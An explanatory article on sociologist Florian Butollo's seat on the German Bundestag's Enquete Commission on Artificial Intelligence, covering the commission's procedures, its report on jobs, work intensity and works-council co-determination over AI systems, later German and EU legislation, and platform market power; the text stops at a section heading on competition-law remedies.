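# Florian Butollo on the Bundestag's Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2020

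## The commission and Butollo's seat on it

Florian Butollo is a German sociologist who studies how digital technology affects work. From 2018 to 2020 he was an outside expert on the Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence (AI) of the Bundestag, the German parliament, in a seat that belonged to Die Linke, the Left Party. An Enquete Commission is a temporary body in which members of parliament (MPs) and outside experts study a broad subject and advise parliament on it. The AI commission presented its report of about 800 pages on 28 October 2020. Its subjects include jobs, working conditions, the rights of employees' representatives and the market power of large digital firms.

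Section 56 of the Bundestag's rules of procedure (*GO-BT*) governs such commissions. The Bundestag may set one up to prepare decisions on extensive and important subjects, and must do so if a quarter of its members demand it. The committee in charge of the rules has issued interpretations that limit the commissions fairly tightly. A 1994 ruling confines them to preparing existing knowledge for parliament's use, since they are not research institutes. A 2000 ruling keeps them out of the formal passage of bills. They can send an opinion to the committee handling a bill, but have no right to see it adopted in full. These general rules date from well before 2018 and establish what members of the AI commission could do, but not what they did.

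The Enquete Commission was one of several expert panels on AI in Germany at the time. In a public discussion published as Burchardt, Kurz and Ullrich (2019), *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the computer scientist Constanze Kurz explained that the Digital Council and the Data Ethics Commission belonged to the government, whereas the Enquete Commission advised only parliament.

The Bundestag set up the commission on 28 June 2018. The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), the Social Democrats (SPD), the liberal FDP and Die Linke, an opposition party, jointly initiated it, according to the SPD's parliamentary group (SPD-Fraktion). Its members first met on 27 September 2018, as Röspel (2018) announced that day in *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein*.

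Two of those members, Schröder and Röspel (2020), later compiled a reader from the report for trade unionists. In its preface, they count 19 MPs, 19 experts, and 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups. The report, Bundestag paper 19/23700, contains 71 special votes, which are signed dissents or additions, and 6 replies to them. An umbrella part covers issues that cut across fields, such as data, discrimination, law and ethics. Six more parts follow, one from each project group, covering the economy, the state, health, work (together with education and research), mobility, and media.

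The work group's part covers the labour market, platform work, the interaction between people and machines, training, and working conditions. It also covers co-determination (*Mitbestimmung*), the legal right of employees' representatives to take part in certain company decisions. These representatives are usually the works council, which a firm's employees elect.

### From nomination to special vote

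Under section 56, the parliamentary groups agree on the experts and the president of the Bundestag appoints them. If the groups cannot agree, each names members in proportion to its strength. The rule normally allows at most nine experts, but this commission had 19. In September 2018 the SPD group announced its four, who were a robotics researcher, a board member of the service union ver.di, the head of a digital policy network and a lawyer. Die Linke had two places for experts, which went to Butollo and the computer scientist Katharina Zweig.

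Experts were not formally bound to the party that nominated them. Aljoscha Burchardt, a computational linguist proposed by the FDP, stressed the day after the first sitting that he belonged to no party and answered only to himself. Kurz, who had sat on an earlier Enquete Commission, agreed that experts are formally independent. Under a 1999 ruling, experts and MPs have the same legal standing inside a commission. The full commission had 19 experts and 19 MPs.

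Parties nevertheless steered the work. Each group had a spokesperson, and Burchardt described the spokespersons' meeting as the small circle that sets the rough direction before the whole commission meets. Under the 1999 ruling, the spokespersons' agreements are only preparatory and bind no one until the commission adopts them by formal decision. Before that decision, each spokesperson must also explain the agreements to the experts their group proposed. Experts thus had a right to hear of a deal in time to oppose it in the full commission, but no right to attend the meeting where the spokespersons made it.

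Hearings gave expert members another way to contribute. Under a 1995 ruling, guests invited by a commission may inform its members but may not join the deliberations. Expert members can question the guests and then help decide what to make of their answers. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 14. Sitzung* shows this sequence in a single sitting. The two spokeswomen of the Data Ethics Commission had twenty minutes to present their results in public, followed by questions and discussion in private. Two MPs then presented the findings of a commission on competition law, and after that the members turned to a project group's draft report.

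The commission's members disagreed from the start about whether to meet in public. The Greens wanted every sitting open. Burchardt, who often agreed with them, opposed this, arguing that a scientist should sometimes be able to speak without an employer watching on television. The commission settled on a mix of open and closed meetings. At least one of the longer ones, the retreat of 29 and 30 November 2019 listed in the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2019), was closed to the public. Burchardt's argument has some merit, but closed meetings mean that outsiders can rarely trace a sentence in the report to the person who argued for it.

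The project groups did the drafting. The committee on the rules decided in 1994 that a commission's report must be understandable on its own, must give reasons for its recommendations, and may not reprint commissioned studies or the minutes of hearings in full as an annex. Members must themselves write the text that presents the views of the commission or of a minority on it. An expert who wanted a finding to reach parliament therefore had to get it into the text of the report itself.

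The groups on the economy, the state and health finished first and published summaries of their provisional results on 18 December 2019. MPs soon used a parliamentary question to press the government to build the recommendations into its AI strategy at once. Provisional results could therefore be used politically long before the final report. The summary from the group on work, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020), is dated 7 September 2020, seven weeks before the commission ended. It gives the majority's position and leaves the special votes for the final report.

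That position became the majority text, the body of the report, which a majority of members approved and whose individual passages are unsigned. On the June 2020 roster, the work group has thirteen full seats: five for the CDU/CSU, three for the SPD, two for the right-wing AfD, and one each for the FDP, Die Linke and the Greens. The economy group has the same distribution. If members voted with the party that had named them, the two governing parties could approve any passage by eight to five, while Die Linke needed allies to get a passage approved.

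Members could still achieve a good deal by persuasion, since members of different parties sometimes want the same thing. Lothar Schröder, the ver.di unionist among the SPD's experts, later compared the report with 21 of the union's demands and marked 15 as met, four as partly met and two as not met. He was an interested party, and the overlap does not prove that he brought it about. But it suggests that labour-side views could find a place in the main report as well as in the dissents.

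Members who lost the argument could write a special vote (*Sondervotum*). This was the only step at which an expert needed nobody's consent. A 1998 ruling gives this right to every member, even one with only an advisory seat, and the dissent becomes part of the report. The text must respect the law and parliamentary order, like any other parliamentary paper, but no majority can edit its argument. Members who disagreed with a special vote could answer with a reply (*Replik*). There were only six replies to 71 special votes, so most disputes in print seem to have ended with the dissent. Röspel (2020), *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*, a press release by the SPD's spokesperson on the commission, describes two years in which members debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled.

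### Butollo's research and role

Butollo came to the subject through research on factories. The dissertation, *The End of Cheap Labor*, is about industrial transformation and "social upgrading" in China. Social upgrading means gains in pay, security and conditions, which may or may not follow when an industry moves into more valuable production. The term comes from research on value chains, the sequences of firms and countries a product passes through before it is sold. The dissertation won several awards, according to *Prof. Dr. Florian Butollo*, a profile by the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin institute for research on the digital society.

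After his work on China, Butollo turned to digitalisation. His second thesis, the *Habilitation* that traditionally qualifies German academics for a chair, brings together 14 papers from 2016 to 2022, a period that covers the commission's whole term. Its title pairs "digital revolution" with "gradual change" and describes the transformation of work as "embedded". A title is limited evidence, but this one suggests that he expects technology to spread slowly through existing firms and institutions, and that he would distrust forecasts of sudden upheaval. In the same years he edited *Marx und die Roboter* ("Marx and the Robots") with Sabine Nuss, a volume that places automation in the tradition of Marxist thought on labour.

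The 2020 papers list Butollo as "Dr.", alongside several colleagues with the title of professor. Butollo received the Habilitation from the University of Göttingen in 2023 and, having become a professor after the commission, now holds a chair in sociology at the Technical University of Berlin, with a focus on the digitalisation of the world of work. Butollo's later work stayed close to the commission's themes and included membership in 2022 and 2023 of a federal labour ministry group on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or assess people's work.

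The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), the roster of 12 June, lists Butollo as a deputy member of two project groups, "AI and the Economy" and "AI and Work, Education, Research". The MP Jessica Tatti was the full member for Die Linke in both. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU chaired the first group and Röspel the second. Zweig was a deputy member of the groups on the state and on media.

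The rest of the roster suggests that each party chose whether its expert or its MP would be the deputy, so the title was probably not a judgement on the expert. Die Linke and the Greens each gave their full seat to an MP in all six groups. In four groups, the FDP instead gave the full seat to an expert, Burchardt or Andrea Martin, and made an MP the deputy.

It is less clear what a deputy was allowed to do, because the roster lists only names and section 56 has no provision on deputies. The rules for ordinary committees apply to Enquete Commissions by analogy, which suggests that Butollo most likely stood in for Tatti and voted in the group only when Tatti was absent. It is also unclear how often Butollo attended and whether deputies spoke and drafted alongside the full members, though they may well have done so in groups where a party had just two people. In the full commission, however,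 Butollo was one of the 19 experts, with the same standing as any MP and the same right to a special vote.

Butollo has one public appearance as a member on record. On 28 September 2020, a month before the report came out, the commission presented its results at an event in Berlin. The Bundestag's programme, *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), lists Butollo on a half-hour panel about the economy and work, whose title described AI as both saviour and bogeyman. The other two speakers, Susanne Dehmel and Sebastian Wieczorek, were experts who held CDU/CSU places on the commission. A photograph in the Bundestag's *Podiumsdiskussion* (2020) confirms that all three took part, but does not record what they argued. Butollo appeared as a specialist rather than as a spokesperson for Die Linke. Experts filled the three subject panels, and MPs then summed up for the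 parties, with Petra Sitte speaking for Die Linke.

These records show Butollo's membership of the commission, the two deputy seats and the panel. A special vote that bears Butollo's name is evidence that Butollo supported its contents, but not that Butollo wrote it alone. Passages of the majority text, and votes on it, can be attributed to Butollo only if a source names Butollo as author, signatory or speaker; a resemblance to Butollo's research is not enough.

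A footnote in the economy group's summary, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), shows why the rule has to be strict. It records a minority opinion that AI as such does not deserve public funding, only AI that serves the common good. The footnote gives no names, so the opinion can't be attributed to Die Linke or its expert in that group, even if readers who know the parties will think of them. Other parties could have held the same opinion, and the roster that lists Butollo's seat dates from six months later. Equally, the absence of Butollo's name from a dissent does not establish that he agreed with the majority.

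## What the report says about jobs and working conditions

The project group "AI and Work, Education, Research" worked under Röspel from October 2019 to June 2020, which its members found too short for so large a subject. According to the Bundestag's summary of their results, they barely discussed the future of social insurance and suggested that another body take it up. The commission thought AI very unlikely to come close to human abilities in the short or medium term, so the group, like the rest of the report, concentrated on weaker systems that organisations already used or could realistically use within a few years.

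### The argument on jobs

The group began by admitting that little was known about AI's effect on employment. Few companies had experience with the technology. In 2020, 6 per cent of companies in Germany used it, and 22 per cent were testing it or planning to. The data were also poor, according to the passages that Schröder and Röspel reprint in their reader. Researchers had to rely on indirect measures of automation or on studies of narrower technologies such as industrial robots. Most of their figures covered whole industries, so they could learn little about how individual firms changed their staffing, training or organisation of work.

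The group lacked direct evidence, so it looked at earlier waves of automation. These had not caused large net job losses, because new jobs had always more than made up for those lost. But employment had shifted heavily between kinds of work, and the new work placed different demands on workers.

The group then gave a reason to doubt that AI would affect jobs as earlier technology had. Early studies suggested that AI could affect quite different tasks from those earlier machines took over, including cognitive work, which had so far been fairly hard to automate. The group wrote that technology would, for the first time, affect planning and directing as well as carrying out instructions. The group left open whether new jobs could make up for losses of this kind.

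The report described one possible outcome, a mismatch, in which some employees suddenly lose their jobs while employers elsewhere search desperately for skilled staff. Its examples of workers at risk were clerks who assess credit or insurance claims, lorry drivers and call-centre staff. A mismatch can do a lot of harm without showing up in national totals, since a dismissed insurance clerk cannot simply fill a vacancy for an electrician. The group conceded that AI's share in such upheavals is difficult to isolate. In the car industry, for instance, digital change coincided with the move to new types of engine.

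The group was cautiously hopeful overall. Germany would have to replace hundreds of thousands of jobs with about as many in new fields, and the group treated success in this as a test of whether digital change was socially acceptable. An ageing population improved the odds, because fewer people would be looking for work, but government, employers and unions would have to act in advance.

The group recommended programmes to fund research on AI's effects on the labour market, in addition to the AI Observatory that the federal labour ministry had set up to spot such effects early. It wanted long-term support for studies inside firms, especially by social and behavioural scientists. It also said that associations, unions and research institutes should help monitor the labour market industry by industry, so that policymakers would know in good time what training to offer. This training should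 prepare employees quickly and continuously for new tasks.

Most of these measures would produce knowledge rather than jobs. The commission could have proposed firm entitlements to training, but it stopped short of what the unions wanted. Schröder compared the report with ver.di's demands and rated a legal right to lifelong training as partly met, and state support for employees who go part-time to train as not met. Schröder rated the demand that AI must create more jobs than it destroys as met, though a parliamentary report can only adopt that as an aim. The group did so in a sketch of working life in 2030, in which AI has increased employment and reduced strain. It presented the sketch as a vision, not a forecast.

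### Support and strain at work

The group expected dangerous, physically heavy and repetitive tasks to decline, and thought AI could help people with complex ones. But it saw a fine line between assistance systems that support workers and those that restrict what workers may decide. Smart glasses, for example, might guide a worker through a task. If they prescribe every step, the worker has less discretion and may have to work faster under tighter control, and the worker's experience may count for less.

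The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's press release *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020), in which Röspel welcomed the publication of the summary on 25 September, repeats the hopeful half of that assessment almost word for word. It mentions employees' fears and calls for a socially just process, but leaves out the warning about discretion, control and experience.

The majority text explains how AI might make work more intense. Companies can use it to meet demands for faster delivery and custom products, and employees then have to keep up. Software that takes over routine tasks leaves people with the mentally harder ones, which adds to their load unless they get relief elsewhere. Employers can also monitor performance more strictly through algorithmic management. The group cited warehouses where algorithms direct the staff and customer-management software that standardises selling.

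The main figure behind this concern comes from the 2016 Good Work Index, an employee survey by the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB), in which 55 per cent of respondents reported that their amount of work had grown in the course of digitalisation. The figure reflects employees' experience of digital technology in general, so it cannot show the effects of AI, and the group acknowledged that no surveys specific to AI existed yet. Respondents also had to separate the effect of technology from other changes in their firms.

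In a second survey, the WSI, a research institute close to the unions, asked works councils why work had become so intense. They mainly blamed thin staffing, poor management, rising orders and bad organisation. Digitalisation ranked behind these. The group therefore warned against blaming technology alone, or assuming that AI must increase the pressure rather than relieve it.

Employees' acceptance of decisions by computers depended heavily on the task. Of people in work, 53 per cent would accept autonomous decisions by computers in spell-checking, but only 6 per cent would accept them in the preselection of job applicants. A user can see and correct a wrong spelling, whereas a rejected applicant may never learn the reason. The group's recommendation that people must continue to make personnel decisions is consistent with the lower figure.

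The group's summary relies on one expert for health and safety law. Sascha Stowasser, of an institute for applied work science, told members in January 2020 that existing law was sufficient for AI, but that technical rules needed updating for devices such as smart glasses and smartwatches. The group put more weight on autonomy. Some control over a situation can pass from a person to the AI system they work with, and the group considered keeping a high degree of freedom to act decisive for employees' job satisfaction.

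### Butollo on automation and gradual change

Butollo was publishing on the same questions. In *Brüche und Kontinuität* ("Breaks and continuity"), a 2019 interview in the welfare journal TUP, he advised readers to look closely at where and how digital technology affects work. In *Designing AI tools to benefit workers*, an essay for the magazine Social Europe, he argued that AI can augment human work if workers' representatives have a say in introducing it. Both positions are compatible with the majority text, but they are general enough that many commission members could have shared them.

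In *Der Technologiewettlauf um Künstliche Intelligenz und seine Pathologien*, Butollo (2025) described the digitalisation of factories as a long search rather than a sudden change, citing one of his own publications from 2020. Forecasters had promised in 2014 that it would add 1.7 per cent to annual growth in six core sectors of the German economy, but the result fell far short. Yet in the same article he expected AI tools to change knowledge work as radically as the personal computer and the internet had.

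Butollo (2026), in *Das knappe Gut Arbeit* ("The Scarce Good of Work"), tried to explain why centuries of automation have led to more work rather than less. He borrowed the idea of a rebound effect from environmental research. Efficient lamps, for example, save less energy than engineers calculate if people then install more of them. In his account, a similar rebound follows labour-saving technology, but it comes from capitalist competition rather than from the technology itself. Firms develop more complex products and longer supply chains, which take labour. People also have to build, adapt and maintain the automated systems, and societies need more work to care for people and to decarbonise the economy.

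The book and the commission's report agree that job losses and labour shortages can exist side by side. Both also question the reassuring argument that new work will appear because it always has, but for different reasons. The project group thought AI might break the pattern by extending automation to cognitive work. Butollo objected that the pattern doesn't explain why new work appeared, and so gives no grounds for predicting that it will appear again. His theory offers a cause, but it depends on firms and consumers continuing to turn savings into expansion. He noted that a society could take the savings as free time instead.

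The two accounts differ more sharply over the main danger. The project group was concerned with whether enough new jobs would appear, while Butollo predicted a lasting shortage of workers, with overwork as the central conflict. His book opens with lorry drivers and clerks, two of the group's examples of jobs at risk. He reported that Germany was short of some 80,000 long-distance drivers and could lack more than 200,000 administrative staff by 2030. He also cited a study of several countries which found that employment had grown by 6 per cent in occupations once classed as easy to automate.

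Butollo and the commission also differ on retraining. The commission relied on it to move people from shrinking to growing occupations, but in a 2026 book Butollo called it mostly unrealistic for workers whose jobs are under threat. If he is right, the commission's main remedy for a mismatch would help far fewer people than it hoped. The book is poor evidence, however, of what he argued in the group in 2020.

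### The 2020 assessment after six years

AI has spread well beyond the few companies that used it in 2020. By 2024, about a quarter of German employees used generative AI at work, according to a survey Butollo cited. The two figures can't be compared directly, because one counts companies and the other counts employees, some of whom use a chatbot without their employer's involvement. Even so, the commission's first explanation for the lack of evidence, that hardly anyone used AI, no longer applies.

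Butollo reported that the number of jobs in Germany reached a record in 2024 despite a very weak economy, while industry had been shedding more than 10,000 jobs a month since the start of that year. His lecture slides from March 2026, *Automation, labour shortages and social conflict* (Butollo, 2026), list growth in total employment for 2025 too. The German labour market came to resemble the mismatch that the project group had described, with dismissals in some sectors and unfilled posts in others. But the industrial losses coincided with a crisis in world trade and doubts about Germany's technological lead, so they are not evidence that AI caused the mismatch. The number of jobs is also an imperfect measure of work because it doesn't account for hours.

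Newer research gives some support to the commission's worry about work intensity. Butollo leads a project on generative AI in journalism, programming, marketing and human resources, and described its results in a November 2025 podcast from the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, *Wie profitieren Arbeitnehmer∗innen von KI?* Marketing agencies can produce material faster, but their clients know this and ask for more. Introducing the tools also takes time, and stress can rise when managers expect unrealistic gains. He writes in his slides that there is no evidence of a lighter burden of work, though the technology is young and relief could still come later.

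Evidence on whether experience loses its value is less settled. For *Generative AI and Changes to Knowledge Work*, Butollo, Haase and colleagues interviewed experts and surveyed users in programming, science and coaching. Their results contradict the expectation that human expertise becomes less important. However, they studied perceptions, and users may not notice that they are slowly losing skills. *KI und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), an overview by the Austrian Academy of Sciences for Austria's parliament, still lists loss of skills among the risks for service workers, including qualified ones.

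In the same podcast, Butollo said that companies and commentators blame AI for far too many job cuts. He attributed the shortage of entry-level jobs to a weak economy and competition among technology firms. He accepted the statement by Amazon's chief executive that AI was not the reason for the 14,000 redundancies the company had announced, and suspected that Amazon was saving money to invest elsewhere. If the money went into AI, as the podcast's host suggested, AI would still have led to the job losses, though without doing the work of the people dismissed. Butollo's better example is the payment company Klarna, which announced that AI would replace 700 jobs and had to take some people back a year later. Such reversals show that firms can overestimate a tool, but they are weak evidence about the more capable systems that followed.

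The hardest test of his explanation comes from US payroll data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed the records of millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the gap among the young has widened steadily since the paper's first version in August 2025. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

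A general downturn should hurt young people in both groups of occupations, so it cannot alone explain the difference between them. A slump concentrated in the technology sector might explain it, especially as firms often stop hiring before they lay off experienced staff. Butollo was speaking to a German audience, before the newest data appeared. The American figures make it hard to dismiss AI as a cause of the trouble at entry level, but they do not show that he was wrong about Germany.

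The American findings also show a weakness in the commission's proposals. The commission analysed risk by task and industry, and correctly expected that stable job totals could hide serious losses and that cognitive work would be exposed. But the American gap is between age groups within the same occupations, so observers who monitor industries would miss it unless they also recorded age and experience. Training for employees also does little for people whom no firm has hired.

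## Co-determination over AI systems at work

Who decides how a firm uses software partly determines whether it eases employees' work or intensifies it. If a German firm has a works council, the Works Constitution Act requires management to share some of these decisions with it. The most important provision for AI is section 87(1) no. 6, under which an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

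The courts have long read the word "intended" broadly. Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues explain in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a guide from the digital industry association Bitkom, that it is enough that a device could monitor employees, whatever the employer plans to do with it. Most AI systems that firms introduce therefore fall under the rule.

In 2020, Section 75 also obliged employers and works councils to protect the free development of employees' personality, but the project group on work noted that councils had no effective right to take the initiative on this. Data protection law determined which data an employer could process, and management and council could bargain only within those limits.

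### Why learning systems strain the law

The project group thought the law still reflected an industrial world in which a machine stayed the same for years after a firm installed it. The works council and management could examine such a machine once and sign an agreement. A learning system keeps adjusting to new data, so after a while the agreement may no longer describe it accurately. The group concluded that the two sides needed agreements letting them monitor a system for as long as the firm used it.

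A 2019 survey by the service union ver.di, which Schröder and Röspel reprint from the report, suggests that practice was far from this. Only 9 per cent of employees' representatives said that their firm fully involved them in planning AI, compared with 23 per cent for its introduction and 15 per cent for its use. Full involvement was therefore most common at introduction, the stage on which the older kind of agreement concentrates. The respondents had an interest in the answer, and 88 per cent wanted stronger rights at the planning stage.

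Later evidence supports the group's diagnosis. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und betriebliche Mitbestimmung*, Köhne, von Richthofen and Send (2023) reported on a January 2022 workshop with 26 works council members and trade unionists. Participants found that the same system could affect two departments differently and change considerably over time, even after a pilot phase. They preferred agreements that set out a procedure to ones that fix technical details. Most belonged to an AI network run by the metalworkers' union IG Metall, so they probably knew more about the subject than the average council member, but they still disagreed about how well a works council has to understand the technology.

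Distance also makes co-determination harder. The project group heard from a German works council member at Amazon and saw in her account an imbalance of power between a global company and a local council. The workshop participants similarly complained that the people in charge of AI projects were often based abroad, for instance in the United States, and knew little about German co-determination.

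### The recommendations and a worked example

The group called for an "update" of co-determination, adopting a sentence from the project group on the economy. The Greens had used the same word in the title of a parliamentary motion in January 2020 (Müller-Gemmeke, Hajduk and colleagues, 2020, *Digitalisierung*).

Under the recommendations, if a firm wanted software to rank job applicants, the works council would take part in setting the system's goal. Management might want people who resemble its most successful staff. If most of those staff are men, software that learns from their files may rank women lower. The council could object to this goal before the firm has spent any money. The project group thought such software could make the workforce more diverse if firms build it well, but could discriminate if the data are lopsided.

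The final report adds that this right should apply whether or not a system uses personal data. With this addition, which is missing from the Bundestag's summary of September 2020, co-determination would no longer depend on whether a system monitors employees. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, assesses people who are not yet employees, so under section 87(1) no. 6 the works council's strongest argument would be that the software also records what the firm's recruiters do.

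The group wanted to bar personnel departments from using data that people cannot control at will. This would probably rule out scoring applicants on involuntary vocal traits, although vendors sell voice and video analysis for recruitment. Firms would also have to use high-quality data, exclude systematic discrimination, and tell applicants that they use the software, for what purpose and by what logic. The group linked such rules to the personality rights in the German constitution, which include dignity and protection from discrimination as well as privacy. It wanted works councils to have an effective say in protecting all of these rights.

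Few works councils could test a ranking model for bias themselves. The group therefore recommended easy access to outside experts, paid for by the employer or from public funds, and suggested that the state consider expanding publicly funded advice centres. It also favoured certificates from neutral bodies, which would give each council an existing assessment to start from.

Once the software is running, people must still make the personnel decisions. This is hard to guarantee. If a recruiter receives 400 applications and opens only the 20 that the software ranks highest, the software has in effect rejected the other 380. The group did not specify how closely a person has to check the software's results. Germany's data protection authorities were more precise in 2024, when they advised that a merely formal human role is not enough and that neither time pressure nor a lack of staff excuses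 accepting a machine's results unchecked.

The recruiters' own jobs change too. Since the software does the sorting, management may give each recruiter more vacancies to fill. The group wanted works councils to have influence over the workload that results from such a system, and a right to propose training without waiting for the employer to offer it.

A year later, the firm retrains the software on its latest recruits, whom the software helped to choose, so any early bias may grow stronger. If the council's rights ended once the software was introduced, it would have no part in the retraining. The group wanted the council to take part in evaluation and further development as well.

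All this could require many negotiations, so the group proposed a framework agreement to settle common questions once, such as who may see the data and how the firm checks for discrimination, followed by short agreements on each application. It expected this to speed up approval, which is a concession to employers.

The recommendations are clearer about procedure than about how much power works councils would have. The group described them as elements that still needed to be spelled out, and wrote mostly of "effective" influence. In the example, it is unclear whether the council could stop the retraining or only comment on it.

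### The case for the existing rules

Some of the evidence supported leaving the law largely unchanged. Sascha Stowasser, who had told the group that existing health and safety law was sufficient, argued that its basic tool, the risk assessment, also suits AI. In a risk assessment, an employer examines a work process for hazards. His argument is plausible for a robot arm or smart glasses, but it has less bearing on co-determination, because assessing hazards does not settle who chooses a system's goals.

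The project group accepted part of this view. In its overview of Germany's strengths and weaknesses, it counted existing safety and data protection law as a good basis for AI. It listed co-determination under both strengths and risks, since a works council can win employees' trust in a system but can also delay innovation. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, employers generally want simple procedures so that they can introduce new systems quickly.

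There is also a good legal argument against reform. Section 87(1) no. 6 covers the use of a device as well as its introduction, and the courts interpret it broadly. A works council could therefore press for regular reviews under the old law. If few agreements included them, the reason may have been habit more than the statute.

The argument fails where a system changes people's work without monitoring them. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court heard a case about employees who used ChatGPT through a web browser. Because the employer had no access to their data, the council had no right of co-determination under this provision. Yet a chatbot may change the pace and content of a job more than many systems that record data. At the planning stage, the council only had rights to be informed and consulted. The group's proposal to involve councils regardless of personal data would have addressed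 both gaps.

### Schröder's scorecard

The union expert Lothar Schröder was largely satisfied with what the commission adopted and marked 15 of ver.di's 21 demands as met. Those 15 include the earliest possible involvement of employees and their representatives, support and advice for works councils, and a binding check for dangers before a firm uses AI.

Schröder marked only two demands as not met, state-funded part-time training and protection for whistleblowers. The second is odd, because the commission's own list of tasks for employees includes blowing the whistle on breaches of the law. The commission thus expected employees to take a risk without, in Schröder's view, offering them the protection the union had asked for.

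Besides the right to lifelong training, Schröder rated three demands as partly met: a fair distribution of work, social insurance contributions from platform operators, and a special law on employees' data. Data protection commissioners and unions had been calling for such a law since 1984. The project group noted that AI could make the demand more pressing, but it proposed more modest measures, such as technical standards and support for the labour ministry's planned index comparing data protection across firms.

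This is one participant's judgement, and it is generous in places. Schröder counted the demand that machines must never give orders to people as met. The group's report insists on human decisions in personnel matters and human control over work processes, but it also describes warehouses where algorithms direct the staff. "Met" therefore means that the commission endorsed an aim, and gives little indication of whether employees could enforce it. Members also fought over co-determination in special votes.

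### The Works Council Modernisation Act of 2021

Parliament soon had a chance to act on the recommendations. In spring 2021 it debated the government's Works Council Modernisation Act together with two rival motions, both listed in the *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2021) of the BDA, the employers' confederation. With its motion "Works Council 4.0", the FDP wanted to use the potential of digitalisation. Die Linke wanted to extend co-determination and spoke of democratising the world of work.

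The act put several of the commission's ideas into law. It made outside expertise on AI easier for works councils to obtain. A council normally has to show that it needs an expert, but when a firm introduces or uses AI, the law now presumes the need, so the employer can no longer object that the council already knows enough. The two sides must still agree on the person, the scope of the work and the cost, and if they don't, the council has to go to court. The act also did nothing about the supply of experts, and Köhne and colleagues found that representatives had trouble finding suitable ones.

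Employers must now inform and consult the works council about planned uses of AI in work processes. Councils may also meet and take decisions by video, as the commission had recommended. In their statement *Betriebsräte*, Kolbe and Röspel (2021), the commission's chairwoman and the chairman of its work group, both of the SPD, also welcomed a new right of initiative on training.

Another clause is directly relevant to the firm with the ranking software. Works councils already had to approve guidelines for selecting people in hiring, transfers and dismissals. Kolbe and Röspel said the act confirmed this right where an AI system makes the selection. The clause's wording is narrower and covers guidelines that an employer draws up with the help of AI. Software that learns its own criteria from old files arguably produces such a guideline, but a firm could dispute that.

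The main omission was what the project group had cared about most. Kolbe and Röspel wanted councils to stay involved while a system was in use and to be able to prevent discriminatory results. They blamed the CDU/CSU, their own coalition partner, for blocking a right covering the whole process. This is one side's account of a dispute within the government, published four months before a federal election. But the act clearly increased councils' knowledge more than their power over a system that keeps changing.

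### Algorithmic management after the commission

Butollo continued to work on the subject after the commission ended. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, his project "Democracy at Work through Transparent and Inclusive Algorithmic Management" ran from September 2021 to August 2023. This is probably the project on regulating algorithmic management that the institute says the European Commission funded. He also belonged to the labour ministry's group on algorithmic management, which was linked to the government's Digital Summit.

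The project's title fits the call in his Social Europe essay for workers' representatives to have a say. But his membership of the ministry's group is not evidence that he shaped its policy.

European law has since become as important as German law. Under the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk, software that screens or rates applicants generally counts as high-risk. A firm that uses such software must assign trained people to oversee it, feed it relevant and representative data, and inform employees and their representatives before using it at work. Applicants can demand an explanation of a decision about them. The Act makes an exception for narrow procedural tasks, and Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that software that analyses CVs by grades might qualify. That interpretation seems generous if recruiters then read the applications in order of grade.

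These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and in February 2026 this was still a proposal. Systems that firms put into service before the duties apply are exempt unless someone changes them significantly. Whether software that learns from each year's recruits stays exempt will depend on what counts as a significant change.

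The AI Act leaves German co-determination intact, so the ranking software now falls under both. Neither gives the works council a general right to approve each later version. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, comes closer to the continuing involvement the project group wanted. Platforms must regularly assess the effects of automated decisions with workers' representatives and consult them before making major changes to such systems. However, the directive applies only to platform work, and consultation is weaker than a right to refuse.

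In December 2025 the European Parliament called for similar consultation in ordinary firms whenever an employer introduces or updates a system that directly affects pay, assessment, tasks or working hours. The European Commission planned to propose a Quality Jobs Act by the end of 2026 that would address algorithmic management.

Such rules matter partly because most German employees have no works council. In a hearing recorded in the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 53. Sitzung* (2023), the SPD member Jan Dieren cited estimates that about 39 per cent of employees had one, down from about 48 per cent in 2002. For employees without one, the AI commission had suggested relying on legislation, industrial standards, and the data protection and safety authorities. Applicants have a right to an explanation under the AI Act whether or not there is a works council, but a rejected applicant has to know about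 that right and use it alone.

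## Platform power, the sharing of gains and the special votes

Co-determination applies inside a single firm. A works council can bargain with its own management, but not with the company that runs the online marketplace where the firm sells, or that holds the data its competitors need. The commission dealt with such companies mainly in the umbrella part and in the reports of the economy and media groups.

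### How data becomes market power

The majority text explains platform power as an imbalance between data-rich and data-poor firms. Learning systems need training data, so a firm with a large collection has an advantage in using AI. In the passage from pages 71 and 72 that Schröder and Röspel reprint, the majority considered it increasingly difficult, or even impossible, for data-poor competitors to challenge such a firm, mainly because they cannot access its data.

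Suppose a new online shop wants to recommend products as well as Amazon does. It can hire good programmers and rent computers, but it lacks the purchase histories of millions of customers. To collect its own, it must first attract customers, who may prefer Amazon because its recommendations are better.

Smaller firms could respond by pooling their data. The majority noted that such plans often fail because the firms might break competition law, which is partly meant to stop competitors from colluding. The law can thus make it harder for smaller firms to compete with the strongest one.

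The argument does not apply equally to every industry. A maker of industrial machines may hold data about its equipment that no internet company has. Dependence also has sources other than data. The German Bundestag's official English summary (2020) lists computing power and cloud services among the areas where Germany and Europe lacked technological independence.

### The remedies and the competition law of 2021

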